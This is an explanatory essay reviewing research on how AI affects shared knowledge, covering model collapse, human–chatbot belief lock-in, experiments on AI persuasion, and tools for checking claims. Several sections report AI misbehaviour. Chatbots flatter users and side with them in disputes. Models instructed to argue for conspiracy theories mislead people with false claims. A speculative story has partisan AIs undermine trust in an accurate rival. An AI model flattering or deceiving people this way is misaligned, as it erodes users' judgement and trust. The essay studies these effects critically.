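The clearest sign that people now contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity there by about a quarter within six months. Activity was already declining, so they isolated ChatGPT's effect by comparing the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics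 forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, so the site lost more than beginners' questions.

The decline has continued, and by the end of 2025 users were asking only a few thousand questions a month, down from around 200,000 at the 2014 peak. The later fall is much larger than the measured effect of ChatGPT, but without a similar comparison it is hard to tell how much of it AI caused.

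Wikipedia has suffered less. *Wikipedia contributions in the wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) found that editing and reading fell more for popular new articles on material ChatGPT could cover than for other articles. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that people were viewing about 8 per cent fewer pages than a year earlier, and blamed both AI and social media. Fewer readers may eventually mean fewer editors, but a drop in page views doesn't show that Wikipedia's articles have become worse or that people know less.

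Some of the activity has moved instead of vanishing. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may now do the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. The effect in the model depends on whether anyone else can learn from that reasoning. A private chat teaches other programmers nothing directly, but if an AI company trains its next system on such chats, that system may pass the solutions on to millions of users. The knowledge would then survive, but with a company instead of on a public page that anyone can read and correct. Researchers would need the companies' records to find out how often this happens.

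### Who else might add to the stock?

In the basic model, everyone learns for the same selfish reason. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies contain people of different ages, including experts whose main work is to preserve and pass on knowledge. She compares them with the grandmothers who, according to the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, helped human families survive by providing for children who were not their own. A retired surgeon who edits a textbook isn't trying to solve a case of her own, so good AI advice gives her no reason to stop editing.

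Robbins is right that even a small, steady contribution of this kind removes the state of zero knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same for "synthetic data", which in their extension means anything AI adds to general knowledge without human effort. The contribution is added to λ*E* in the equation for the stock of general knowledge.

The effect depends on how much experts or machines add to the stock. In the example, human learning almost stops when the AI's precision is 3. If experts or machines then add 0.1 each period, about 4 per cent of what everyone added before AI, the stock settles at 0.95, and people are right about both parts 64 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent originally. A contribution of 0.47, about a fifth of the original amount, would be enough to make people as well off as they were before AI, because they would also save nearly all their effort.

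Human experts may not be a lasting source of shared knowledge. A surgeon who writes a textbook learned her trade on thousands of ordinary cases. If AI handles those cases, there may be nobody able to take over the textbook in thirty years. This is less of a risk for what grandmothers know, because they don't need an entry-level job to learn it.

AI already produces some general knowledge. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are useful to biologists everywhere, and Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices, and others that prove theorems using proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. But a proof that passes this check establishes only the statement that someone wrote for the program. A mathematician still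 has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem and that the theorem is worth knowing.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to help most where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. Checking a claim about a new drug's side effects, however, requires giving the drug to patients and waiting. General knowledge could therefore grow quickly in mathematics while shrinking in fields where checking is slow.

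AI can also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's rough fix into clear documentation. At moderate levels of AI precision, this benefit might well outweigh the loss of the effort that AI displaces. But in the extension of the model that includes this benefit, sharing has to improve extremely fast to keep up as precision rises. With the example's elasticity, each extra unit of precision would eventually have to make sharing about 150 times as effective.

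### Models that learn from their own output

The AI in this model never gets worse, since its precision stays the same even when its users know nothing. Real AI models learn mostly from text that people wrote, but AI now writes some of the text that their successors learn from. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on the first one's output, and so on. Later models lost rare material first and eventually wrote nonsense, a failure known as model collapse.

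Rare words can be lost by chance alone. If a word appears once in a text of 30,000 words, a random sample of 30,000 words drawn from that text with replacement has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the word can't use it, and neither can later models that learn only from that model's output.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained twelve successive generations of a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. When each generation learned only from the last one's output, about four in five rare words disappeared. About half survived when a tenth of each generation's training text was fresh human writing, and about 86 per cent survived when half was. Selecting the output that looked most like typical human text made the loss worse, removing almost all the rare words, presumably because text containing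 them looks less typical.

In Shumailov's experiments, synthetic data mostly replaced human data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that models avoid collapse when synthetic data is added to the existing data instead. Le found the same. On a standard measure of how badly a model predicts human writing, models trained only on synthetic text became four to eight times worse, while those trained on all the accumulated text became 1.3 to 1.4 times worse. Developers have good reason to keep their old data, and their models have continued to improve as AI-written text has spread across the web.

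Archives do go out of date, however. In Le's theory, the share of facts that a long line of models gets right settles at

*q* = φ/[1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − *u*)],

where φ is the share that fresh human writing supplies each generation, σ is the chance that copying preserves a fact, and *u* is the chance that the fact changes. With φ at 0.2, perfect copying and no change, the models eventually get everything right. If copying loses a tenth of the facts each generation, they know only 71 per cent. If copying is perfect but a tenth of the facts change, they are again right about 71 per cent, and give outdated answers for the rest. Old text can't prevent this second kind of error, and may make it worse.

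### Does worse AI send people back to work?

People might notice that AI has become unreliable and start finding things out for themselves again. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) study a game in which this can happen in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. Pairs of people share the benefits of joint work. Each person can do her part herself at cost *c*h, let AI do it at a lower cost *c*a, or do nothing. If both work themselves, each receives a benefit of *b*, half from each partner's contribution. The benefit of AI work is *b* − *mx*, which falls as the share *x* of people using AI rises, because models increasingly learn from their own output.

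In one of their cases, *b* = 4.5, *c*h = 2 and *c*a = 1.5. Without AI, everyone works and each person ends up with 2.5. If *m* is 0.4, everyone switches to AI and gets 2.6. If *m* is 2, people switch until half of them use AI. At that point, an AI user's contribution is worth 0.5 less to her than her own work would be, which cancels the 0.5 she saves, so nobody gains by switching either way. Everyone then gets 2.25, less than the 2.5 they got without AI.

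The same loss occurs with other numbers, as long as some people still work for themselves while others use AI. Those who work for themselves get as much from their own contribution as before, but less from their partners. The AI users do no better, or more people would join them, so everyone is worse off than they were without AI. AI still helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing meetings, although Baumann and colleagues warn that the habit of using it for these tasks may spread to more important work.

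Their argument requires AI work to be no better than human work, and to get worse as more people use AI. Both assumptions are doubtful for many tasks. A developer whose new model is worse than the old one can keep selling the old one, so quality should fall mainly where the world has changed since the old model was trained. The result therefore applies better to journalism than to translating old letters.

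Even so, this society doesn't collapse, because human work becomes relatively more attractive as AI gets worse, and that stops the decline. Le similarly concludes that when people can either ask a model or find things out for themselves, some always have to keep doing the latter, like the villagers who tested wells in the earlier example.

Knowledge collapse requires the opposite response, in which people have less reason to learn as shared knowledge declines. That could happen in medicine, where examining a patient closely is of little use to someone who doesn't understand disease. It is harder to imagine in programming, where someone who works out a new piece of software that a chatbot can't explain has something valuable to sell. The model also assumes that people must supply the general knowledge themselves, but a patient can benefit from the right prescription without knowing why it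 works. If AI provides the whole answer, users can remain ignorant with little harm to themselves as long as someone keeps the AI up to date.

### Losing the ability to recover

People who want to start learning again may find that they no longer can. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models a skill that people maintain by exploring unfamiliar problems. If *z* is the level of the skill, between 0 and 1, and *s* is the amount of exploring, the skill changes at the rate

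η*s z*^γ(1 − *z*) − ρ(1 − *s*)*z*.

The first part is the gain from practice, and the second is the loss from routine work. In Battu's example, η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, and *s* falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 when people use it as much as possible. The skilled state disappears once use passes 58 per cent of the maximum. If people then give up AI completely, they recover as long as *z* is still above 0.05. If they only cut their use to half the maximum, *z* must be above 0.29 for them to recover.

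These thresholds exist because Battu sets γ above 1, which means skill is harder to rebuild when little of it is left, perhaps because the mentors have gone. With γ between 0 and 1, people recover by themselves. A γ above 1 is plausible for surgery, which people learn from other surgeons, but less so for skills that a patient reader can learn from a book. AI could instead lead users to explore more than they did without it, if it asks for their own diagnosis first or suggests rival explanations for them to test.

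A society could also lose its ability to distinguish new knowledge from reworded old material. In Nguyen's *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era* (2026), this ability declines as derivative work accumulates, because reviewers have more to read and worse examples to learn from. In the main simulation, it falls too low to repair about nine years before research itself becomes trapped in decline. Official measures of innovation still look healthy at that point because reviewers mistake derivative work for discoveries. Research subsidies would then mostly pay for more derivative work.

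The nine years result from the chosen parameters and are not a forecast. The trap depends on AI helping people rework old ideas more than it helps them find new ones. If AI helps discovery at least as much, the feedback reverses. Nguyen also uses the share of scientific abstracts that AI has altered as a measure of declining quality. By September 2024 that share was about 22 per cent in computer science and 8 per cent in mathematics. But an altered abstract may still report a real discovery, for example when a scientist has asked a chatbot to correct her English.

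## Can people and chatbots reinforce each other's errors?

A chatbot's answers depend partly on what its users believe, because developers train it on text people write and answers people prefer. Users in turn change their minds after talking to it. An error could therefore pass from people to a chatbot and come back to them looking like independent confirmation.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The paper supports this claim with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

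### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 residents of a town want to know how much lead is in their water. Each tests it once a week, and the results vary at random around the true level. Each resident combines her results with a chatbot's estimate, which is itself based on the estimates residents form this way. She treats the chatbot as a separate source, although its estimate already includes hers, and the chatbot's developer likewise treats the residents' estimates as independent of the chatbot's. They therefore count the same test result again each time it passes between the residents and the chatbot.

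Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to the evidence each resident claims to have, and λ₂ the weight each resident gives to the evidence behind the chatbot's estimate. A weight of 1 means taking the claim at face value. If *N* is the number of residents plus the chatbot, each round trip multiplies the weight of an old test result by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

This is the loop gain described earlier. If it is above 1, the copies of old results multiply until new results no longer matter. With *N* = 101, the gain is above 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1, so the loop can lock a belief in even if both sides discount what they hear by almost 90%.

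Qiu and colleagues state that the probability of reaching the truth is zero above this threshold and one otherwise. As printed, their theorem is about the average of each person's own measurements, but their proof is about the aggregate belief, which combines a person's own evidence with everyone else's. They must mean the aggregate belief, because an average of more and more unbiased measurements converges on the truth whatever the chatbot does. A resident could therefore collect many accurate measurements and still believe the wrong figure.

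The theorem doesn't determine how wrong the figure will be. Suppose the test kits read 10 units too high for the first ten weeks and are accurate afterwards, and the chatbot does no tests of its own. The model's equations then give these long-run results.

| Both trust weights | Loop gain | Weight of all tests after week 10 | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | Approaches 100% | 0 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 39% | 6.1 units |
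| 0.2 | 4 | 0.1% | 10.0 units |
| 1 | 100 | Almost none | 10.0 units |

If the kits are never faulty and only vary at random, the final belief is still false in the theorem's sense, but only slightly wrong. The errors in 100 people's early results mostly cancel out, leaving an error 2 to 10 per cent as large as the typical error in a single test. Lock-in does serious harm only if most people's early evidence was wrong in the same direction, or if the world later changes.

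The threshold is also harder to reach in a large population than it looks. A million users would need weights of only 0.001, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the chatbot treats the whole population's evidence as equal to one average person's, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the loop gain is just λ₂, so users would have to take the chatbot's claims at more than face value to cross the threshold.

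### Would nobody notice?

The model assumes that residents keep double counting forever, however strange the result. With both weights at 0.11, after 100 weeks each resident is as confident as if she had seen about 750,000 tests, although the whole town has done only 10,000. Anyone who asked how many tests there had been would see that something was wrong. But a real chatbot doesn't usually give such a number, and a user who hears only that the evidence is strong has no number to check.

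If people did notice, the town would recover. Suppose both weights fall from 0.11 to 0.09 after those 100 weeks. The old copies now shrink with each round trip, while residents still have all their own results. The inherited conviction makes up half of an average resident's belief after about 65 more weeks, and only 2 per cent after 100. A more general version of the theorem, which lets trust change over time, also requires the loop gain to stay above 1. For lock-in to last, people would have to keep trusting the chatbot even as it repeatedly contradicted their own tests, and the model doesn't explain why they would.

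A developer could also break the loop, for example by giving less weight in training to users who have already asked the chatbot about the same subject. Chatbots also learn from sources other than their users' opinions, including measurements and the results of running computer programs. Qiu and colleagues leave open how much such influences, or fact-checking by users, would counteract the loop.

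### A hundred simulated people

The simulation replaced people with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. Each copy started with an opinion, taken from a Reddit debating forum, on a topic such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, each copy consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that could see the group's opinions, and then stated an updated view. The group moved close to one extreme on all four topics and in all eight runs.

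The instructions made this outcome likely. They told each simulated person that the authority was an expert, required an unambiguous stance and ruled out calling the issue complex. The simulation also introduced no new evidence. It shows that a group can lose its variety of opinion this way, but not that a group would settle on a factual error, because the topics were mostly matters of judgement.

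### What 167,000 people asked ChatGPT about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT on a free website over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with general subjects at the top and specific ones at the bottom. Their main measure of diversity is high if two random concepts usually belong to distant branches. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 1 if all the concepts were unrelated, and 0.5 if they all came from a single branch containing a thousand concepts. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

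| Test, using the main measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 conversations | Diversity rose |
| Change in trend when a new version arrived | Downward at all three dates |
| Effect of new versions on the same heavy users | Downward, *p* = 0.07 |

The opposite trends in the first two rows give little evidence of a general loss of diversity. The third row is more interesting because the website switched versions on a particular day, while most other influences on what people talk about change gradually. But one of the three downturns was not statistically significant on most of the alternative measures, and one of those measures showed an upturn instead. The *p*-value in the last row means that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, which is above the usual threshold of 5 per cent.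 All six versions of this test showed a decline, which was statistically significant in two of them.

A new version might also change what people ask for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. If it writes better essays, more students may ask it the same few essay questions. Qiu and colleagues call these results early evidence and say they don't know why diversity dropped.

Even a clear fall in diversity would not show that people's beliefs had become less accurate. Opinions about what causes cholera became less diverse once doctors accepted that it was a bacterium. WildChat's measure also covers the subjects people discuss, not the positions they take. It would rate a thousand people as uniform if they all argued with ChatGPT about abortion, and as diverse if they accepted everything it told them about different subjects. A loss of diversity is more worrying when it removes people who would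 have kept testing an unpopular idea, but counting concepts can't identify them.

### Does AI make people write and think alike?

Experiments on writing can separate the AI's contribution from the person's. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote with and without a language model. Different people's essays were more alike when they used a model that its developer had adjusted to suit users' preferences, but not when they used the unadjusted version. The similarity came mainly from the model's sentences, and the text people wrote themselves was as varied as it was without a model.

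AI suggestions can also affect people's own writing style and opinions. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions led Indian participants to write more like Americans. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side of a debate about social media. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

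If millions of people used an assistant with the same slant, their opinions would probably become more alike. The survey came straight after the writing, though, so it doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted.

### An AI that follows opinion too closely

A chatbot could also distort a society's beliefs without making anyone overconfident, by giving some people's evidence too much influence. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, as good as anyone else's, and never gets another. People then repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to with the answer of an AI that learns from everyone's opinions. Eventually they all agree, and their shared opinion is most accurate if every piece of evidence has counted equally.

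Suppose a majority group makes up two thirds of the population and a minority group the rest, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Without AI, the majority's evidence ends up with 78 per cent of the influence, when it should have 67 per cent. Now suppose there is also an AI that gives everyone equal weight. A "fast" version replaces 90 per cent of its estimate with current opinion in each round, and a "slow" version replaces 1 per cent.

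| Reliance on the AI | Majority's influence, fast AI | Majority's influence, slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups 50% | 69% | 67% |
| Majority 10%, minority 90% | 83% | 68% |
| Majority 90%, minority 10% | 55% | 66% |

In the last two rows, the fast AI leaves society further from the right answer than having no AI. Adjusting its training doesn't solve the problem if nobody knows which group will rely on it more. Giving each group the same total weight would reduce the majority's influence from 83 to 76 per cent in the second row, but from 55 to 43 per cent in the third. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that above a certain speed of updating, practically no choice of training weights reliably improves on having no AI when the degree of segregation and patterns of use can vary. Below that speed, a range of weights does.

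The slow AI does well because it stays close to its first reading of people's opinions, taken before they had influenced one another. Being slow has no disadvantage in the model because no new information ever arrives, but an AI that took a year to absorb new information would be useless during an epidemic. The result therefore supports keeping a record of people's independent judgements more than it supports slowing down all updates.

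Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. For example, a fishing village might know about fish stocks and a farming village about soil. Each subject has a local AI that learns only from the village that knows the subject, and that village relies on the AI more than the other village does. In this model, local AIs always improve on having no AI. Replacing them with a single global AI makes beliefs about at least one subject less accurate, because the weights that suit one subject don't suit the other.

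This argument applies only to an AI that gives the same people the same weight on every subject. A large chatbot could learn to rely on fishermen for one question and farmers for the other. The model also makes ignorance look more harmful than it is, because people who know nothing about a subject start with an estimate of zero, and their neighbours average it in as if it were evidence.

### When a biased AI teaches people

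Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested part of the loop on people. Fifty participants saw sets of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

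The AI exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced a 3-point bias. But when they trained it on random labels with the same slight lean towards "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If the labels are unrelated to the faces, the best way to predict the labels is to always give the most common one.

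New participants then judged further sets, saw the AI's answer to each one and could change their own. Before they saw any of the AI's answers, they were unbiased on average. By the last block of trials, 61 per cent of their initial answers were "more sad", even though they gave these before seeing the AI's answer to the same set. People who saw other people's answers instead developed no such bias. Part of the difference came from who participants thought had given the answers, since they changed their own much more often when told that human answers came from an AI.

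In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that exaggerated the percentage made their own estimates more biased, and an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both influenced them about equally. People may therefore be slow to notice that an AI is misleading them, which supports one assumption of the lock-in model. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports a similar amplification of bias in several groups of adults who judged images of white men and women with the help of a simulated AI.

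In the faces experiment, Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the AI on the answers of the people it had influenced. The bias grew from 3 points to 11 in one pass from people to the AI and back, and it might have kept growing with more passes. But participants who worked alone lost most of their initial bias with practice, so their own perception worked against it, as it did for the people who watched the light in the dark room.

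### Chatbots that agree with everyone

Chatbots also tend to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) notes that a chatbot is likely to tell a user who asks whether films are getting longer that she has a point, and to say the same to one who asks whether they are getting shorter. This is partly because chatbots are trained on users' approval, and people like to hear that they are right.

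A chatbot that always agrees can make a user much more confident in a hunch. Suppose she thinks the hunch is as likely to be true as false, and believes that the chatbot agrees with 80 per cent of true ideas and 40 per cent of false ones. Each time it agrees, she doubles her odds that the hunch is true. If it actually agrees with everything and she asks about the hunch in five different ways, she will end up 97 per cent sure without having learned anything. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a model in which even a user who reasons perfectly can spiral into delusion when talking to a flattering AI.

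Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured flattery and its effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Eleven language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had decided that the writer of each post had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

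In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that did not flatter. Those who got the flattering chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In a separate experiment, the effect was no weaker when participants thought the advice came from an AI rather than a person. Some of the gap may be due to the other chatbot persuading people that they were wrong, and the experiments did not test whether the effects lasted. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are no longer the newest.

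Political opinions respond in a similar way. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people on subjects such as gun control and abortion. According to PsyPost, the researchers concluded that people's preference for flattering AI, and their failure to notice the flattery, could create echo chambers.

In the lock-in model, a chatbot learns from everyone and gives everyone the same answer, which makes their opinions more alike. A chatbot that flatters users by agreeing with each of them instead leaves their opinions as far apart as they were, or further, and makes the users more sure of themselves. A society could therefore be losing its ability to correct errors while its opinions remained as diverse as ever, and a study like the one of WildChat would not detect the problem.

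The two processes may also combine in a loop with a single user. With one person and one chatbot, the loop gain is λ₁λ₂, so lock-in requires much more trust than it does with a hundred users. A chatbot that adopts its user's view completely has a λ₁ of 1, and a user who regards the chatbot as wiser than herself provides the remaining trust needed for lock-in. Researchers at Penn State and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 38 people's everyday conversations with a chatbot over two weeks, and report that storing details about a user can make the chatbot more likely to agree with her. A lone user's errors would also be larger. If the loop gain is 1.21 in both cases, random variation in the tests leaves her with a lasting error ten times as large as that of a town of 100, because she has nobody else's results to cancel out her own.

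### Speculation: a different AI for every creed

Ozzie Gooen imagines how such loops could divide a whole society in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (2025), which he labels speculative fiction. In the story, set in 2028, supporters of Donald Trump mostly use one AI, the far left uses another and people in the middle use a third. The most accurate AI has few users because it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and a partisan rival becomes very good at making people distrust it.

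At first, the accurate AI wins money by betting against the others. The others then start agreeing with it about anything people can soon check, and disagree only on questions that are very hard to test. They also give their users reasons to think the bets don't matter. The groups then compete for people who haven't yet chosen an AI, since they are much easier to persuade than committed believers. Eventually almost everyone relies on an AI that defends what they already believe.

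The most plausible part of the story is its distinction between questions that people can check and those they can't. Someone who uses a partisan AI to fill in her tax return will want the right figure, and the accidents of timing discussed earlier also had the most influence on beliefs that get little feedback. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence for another step, since their participants preferred the chatbot that made their judgement worse. An AI could also make a closed group such as a sect easier to maintain, because it can answer each member's doubts at once, at any hour, without the group having to send someone.

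The weakest step is the last one, in which nearly everyone commits to one AI for good. Even the Unification Church soon lost most of its converts, and switching chatbots is much easier than leaving a sect. People would also have colleagues, relatives and neighbours who use other AIs. Gooen asks how much of an advantage more honest AI systems will have in persuading people, and his scenario depends on that advantage being small.

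## Does AI make it easier to establish the truth or to obscure it?

A feedback loop can carry a society towards good or bad ways of forming beliefs, depending partly on whether AI helps true claims more than false ones. AI could favour the truth by making lies easier to catch, or by arguing better for true claims than for false ones. Researchers have begun to test both possibilities.

### How checking could reward honesty

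Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) contrasts a high-honesty equilibrium, in which liars risk their reputations, with a low-honesty one, in which lies are so common that nobody bothers to punish them. Making claims easier to check could help a society reach the high-honesty equilibrium, because people have less reason to lie if others are likely to find out.

Suppose a politician gains 2 from a lie. If someone exposes it, he loses 10 when all other politicians are honest, and proportionally less when fewer are, because voters who think all politicians lie hardly care about one more lie. If a share *h* of politicians are honest and checkers expose a share *p* of lies, he loses an average of 10*ph* per lie. He does better by being honest if *h* is above 0.2/*p*, which is the tipping point.

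Checkers also make mistakes. If they label a share *f* of true statements as lies, an honest politician loses 10*fh* on average, and the tipping point rises to 0.2/(*p* − *f*).

| Lies exposed | True statements branded as lies | Share of honest politicians needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 100% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two limits of the mechanism. Even perfect detection can't rescue a society in which fewer than 20 per cent of politicians are honest, because exposure does liars so little harm there. And a checker who exposes half of all lies but labels 30 per cent of true statements as lies encourages less honesty than one who exposes only a quarter of lies but makes no false accusations.

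The liar's audience also has to learn that the claim was a lie. A voter who privately asks a chatbot about a speech may avoid a mistake, but the politician loses at most one vote.

### The tools Forethought proposes

Forethought proposes five kinds of tool that could make checking cheap enough to change people's incentives.

| Tool | What it would do | Rough cost | State in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
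| Notes on any content | Add context to misleading material anywhere online, if a broad range of readers find it helpful | 1 to 10 cents per short post | In use on X, where AI had begun to write some notes |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Mark loaded language, selective quotation and misrepresented sources | At least $1 per hour of reading, and perhaps hundreds | Early versions, not yet built into ordinary reading software |
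| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on their past facts, predictions and promises | Cents to hundreds of dollars per person | Early prototypes |
| Tests of AI honesty | Rank AI systems on bias, flattery, manipulation and how well their confidence matches their accuracy | No estimate | Tests of single traits, such as flattery |
| Provenance tracing | Show the chain of sources behind a claim, back to the original data | No estimate | No complete system |

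Researchers could test an AI chatbot's honesty by asking it to judge the same argument twice, attributed first to the chatbot's developer and then to a rival company. If the verdict changes, the chatbot is biased.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to provenance tracing, but notes that errors could accumulate as AI moves from one source to the next. If the AI interprets each source correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will get a chain of ten completely right only 60 per cent of the time.

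Forethought expects the social obstacles to be harder than the technical ones for several of these tools. Most people won't go looking for them, so the tools may have to be built into the websites and browsers people already use. People also have to trust them. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worries that half the public would see even a perfectly fair AI as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. The reader suggests building an AI whose training data anyone can inspect.

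### An AI that can argue either side

The most hopeful early evidence came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. More than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their particular reasons for believing it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not risen again two months later. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly ever change such beliefs.

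But the experiment didn't show whether AI was good at spreading the truth or just good at persuasion. To find out, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each then talked to an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. The researchers allowed the AI to lie in all but one of the versions below. The figures are changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

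| AI model | After arguments for the theory | After arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When an AI was free to lie, neither its arguments for a conspiracy theory nor its arguments against it had a consistent advantage on average. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative. In the first experiment, though, the arguments against it moved 16 per cent of people's beliefs by at least 40 points, while the arguments for it moved 7 per cent that far.

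Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to spread conspiracy theories by about two thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. In about one conversation in seven, it failed to argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it instead. But it could still mislead people with true facts. For example, an AI could correctly tell someone that the CIA secretly drugged people in the 1950s and leave her to conclude that the government now sprays drugs from aircraft.

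GPT-5.2, a fourth model that was current at the time, mostly did not follow the instruction to argue for the conspiracy theory, and people who talked to it believed the theory 14 points less afterwards. So a developer can build a capable AI that resists spreading falsehoods, but these results do not suggest that greater capability alone is enough. Developers have since replaced all these models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

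The damage was easy to undo in the first experiment. The researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory then fell to almost 6 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, though, someone who uses AI to deceive people won't tell them afterwards, and people who suspect nothing have no reason to look for a correction.

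People were also more cautious about what they would pass on than about what they believed. Among people who heard arguments against a theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Among those who heard arguments in favour, it rose by about 9 points with both Claude and Grok, though neither rise was quite statistically significant. If people behave this way outside an experiment, AI-generated falsehoods will spread less easily from person to person than AI-generated corrections. But the participants knew their posts would not go online.

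### Persuasion by sheer quantity

Political questions are a harder test, because many have no accepted answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The most persuasive strategy, supplying facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point.

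The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and better instructions by up to 27 per cent, but where these methods made AI more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. One method generated at least a dozen possible replies and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. It may therefore be hard to keep persuasive models from people who don't care about accuracy.

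Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later ran experiments comparing AI with skilled humans, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They offered human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues and research them in advance. They measured each group's effect against that of a non-political conversation.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions, in percentage points | Further effect of AI |
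|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | +8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | +5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | +5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | +4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 | +4.1 |

The AI won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

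Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People could hardly tell them apart, since the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether they felt the other side had made things up (*r* = 0.05). Their own judgement therefore gives them little protection against an AI that lies, just as it gave little to the people who discussed conspiracy theories.

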